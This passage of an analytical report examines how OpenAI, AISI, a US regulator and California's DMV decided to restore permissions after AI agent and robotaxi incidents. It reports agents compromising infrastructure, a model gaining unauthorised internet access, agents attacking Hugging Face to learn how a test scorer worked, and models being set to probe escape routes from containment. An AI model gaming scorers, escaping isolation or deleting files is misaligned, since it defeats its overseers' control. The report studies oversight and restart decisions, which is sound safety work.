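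OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and supporting software from its public products. It is hard to base a decision on a ratio without knowing the underlying rates. For example, a fall from 10% to 0.1% would bring an agent well within the company's 1% limit for shell commands but leave it far too unreliable to be allowed to erase customer databases.

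Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September, after the second restart, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This suggests that checking workloads one by one had left some gaps. It doesn't prove that the controls OpenAI introduced in August failed, because the model may have been running under different ones.

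Training resumed on 23 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and, according to Reuters, barred internet access. This time OpenAI tested the barriers by having its strongest models search for ways out, as *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Their findings concerned escapes from isolated machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Such attacks test a barrier better than the same number of ordinary tasks, which seldom put any pressure on it. However, a later, more capable model may find a route that today's models missed.

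### Restrictions on Anthropic's models

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were available again on 1 July. The restrictions concerned whether customers could use the models at all, not what one agent could do without approval.

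The case is relevant mainly because someone outside the developer had the power to decide. It is a poor guide to how much evidence should restore an agent's permission, because a model's availability affects thousands of customers with different tools and safeguards. No single operational profile or failure rate describes all of their work.

AISI's Mythos 5 agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, less than four weeks after the restrictions on the model ended. This doesn't show that lifting the restrictions was a mistake, because AISI had given the model internet access and switched off safeguards that customers can't switch off. But a company that gives its own agent unusual tools or permissions can't rely on a government's decision to let people buy the model.

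### Cruise's driverless permits

California's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, is an older case in which the regulator and the developer were clearly separate. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still collect evidence under supervision.

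The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before applying for reinstatement, and said it would not approve an application until Cruise had completed them to the department's satisfaction. It announced no time limit and no required number of clean miles. A mileage requirement would have been impractical for judging the risk of fatal accidents. By the RAND calculation described earlier, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers, which would take a fleet of 400 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, almost 19 years.

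Regulators also needed to be able to trust the company's own account, and miles driven without incident could not have established that trust. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video of the accident, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody had told the regulators about the dragging. A regulator that has to rely on a company's records has good reason to check first whether they are complete.

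Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to update their software. In 2024 it returned to the road in stages, first with people driving the cars and then with safety drivers supervising the software. It never regained its driverless permits in California, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so nobody knows what evidence would have satisfied the state's DMV.

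### Safeguards instead of counts

The table leaves out the restrictions on Anthropic's models, which were not a decision about what an agent or vehicle could do unsupervised.

| Decision | Main basis or condition | What came back | Who judged the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, October 2026 | Three changes to how it runs tests | Most tests, with tighter control of internet access | AISI |
| OpenAI, 7 July 2026 | Repair of a known weakness | Cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
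| OpenAI, August 2026 | New isolation and monitoring | Some workloads, but not the largest training run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Containment that its own models had attacked | Training, without internet access | OpenAI |
| California DMV, from 2023 | Steps set by the regulator | No driverless permits | The DMV |

None of these organisations is known to have required a set number of clean trials. One good reason is that the new safeguards changed what they needed to know. In October, OpenAI took away its models' internet access and asked whether the barrier would hold, rather than whether the models could now be trusted with the internet. The company whose agent deleted files could do something similar by letting the agent run shell commands again only on folders with protected backups. A clean run would then matter less, because a failure would do less damage.

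A count matters more when an organisation wants to give back exactly the authority it withdrew. OpenAI's restart on 7 July came closest to this, since the same kind of test resumed with the same kind of agent after a repair. It also failed the fastest of the restarts because, as with the repairs discussed earlier, OpenAI had identified one cause but not all of them.

Returning in stages helped limit the risk in August, when OpenAI held back its largest run. The process was far less formal than the recovery pathways researchers have proposed, because OpenAI published no thresholds for moving between stages. Cruise defined its stages more clearly, starting with a person in the driving seat and ending with no one there. But the company never reached the last stage, so its experience doesn't show that such a path leads to safe operation.

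These cases can't show which method works best. Each organisation changed several things at once, so a period without failures afterwards could be due to any of the changes, or to chance. The September failure doesn't show that stricter safeguards were useless, because there might have been several failures without them.

The cases are also a biased sample. Organisations are more likely to publish failures that outsiders have noticed, and a company that restores an agent's permission after 300 clean tasks has no reason to announce it. Even if the four completed restarts by AISI and OpenAI were a random sample, finding no count in any of them would be compatible with organisations using counts in up to 53% of such decisions. The evidence is weaker still because three of the four come from one company. An organisation may also have used a count that it never published.

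### Who decides

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff needed a reason to stop the test and didn't think they had one. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, responders are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, but the disruption is small compared with the weeks of training lost after the break-in.

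OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can approve restarts. Its workload checks put the burden of proof on the case for resuming, but OpenAI both made that case and judged it. OpenAI says the pauses caused great cost and delay to its research, so it had a strong reason to find the evidence sufficient. It also had strong reasons to be careful, including the damage another incident would do to its reputation, and it kept its largest run on hold.

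OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the planned repairs. Outsiders had a narrower role. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI without payment. They studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, but their scope excluded the planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted.

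Their work still shows why a second opinion is useful. OpenAI said that looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible. Hiding the solutions would be a reasonable repair under the first explanation but would do little under the second. OpenAI's account also discusses the scorer and the impossible tasks, so the two explanations differ partly in emphasis, but that difference affects which repair comes first.

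AISI was independent of the companies whose models it tested, but it was deciding whether to resume its own tests. In August it said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. The DMV was the only decision-maker in the table with no stake in the work resuming. Its independence was less useful while it lacked the full facts about the accident, and a regulator also suffers few of the consequences if it withholds permission for too long.

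A company usually can't ask a regulator to rule on one agent's shell commands, but it can keep the decision away from the engineers who repaired the agent. They should present the evidence, and someone who doesn't depend on the agent's work should decide. That person needs to see every earlier warning as well as the retest results. At OpenAI in July, the people handling the incident didn't have a warning that colleagues had seen six weeks earlier.
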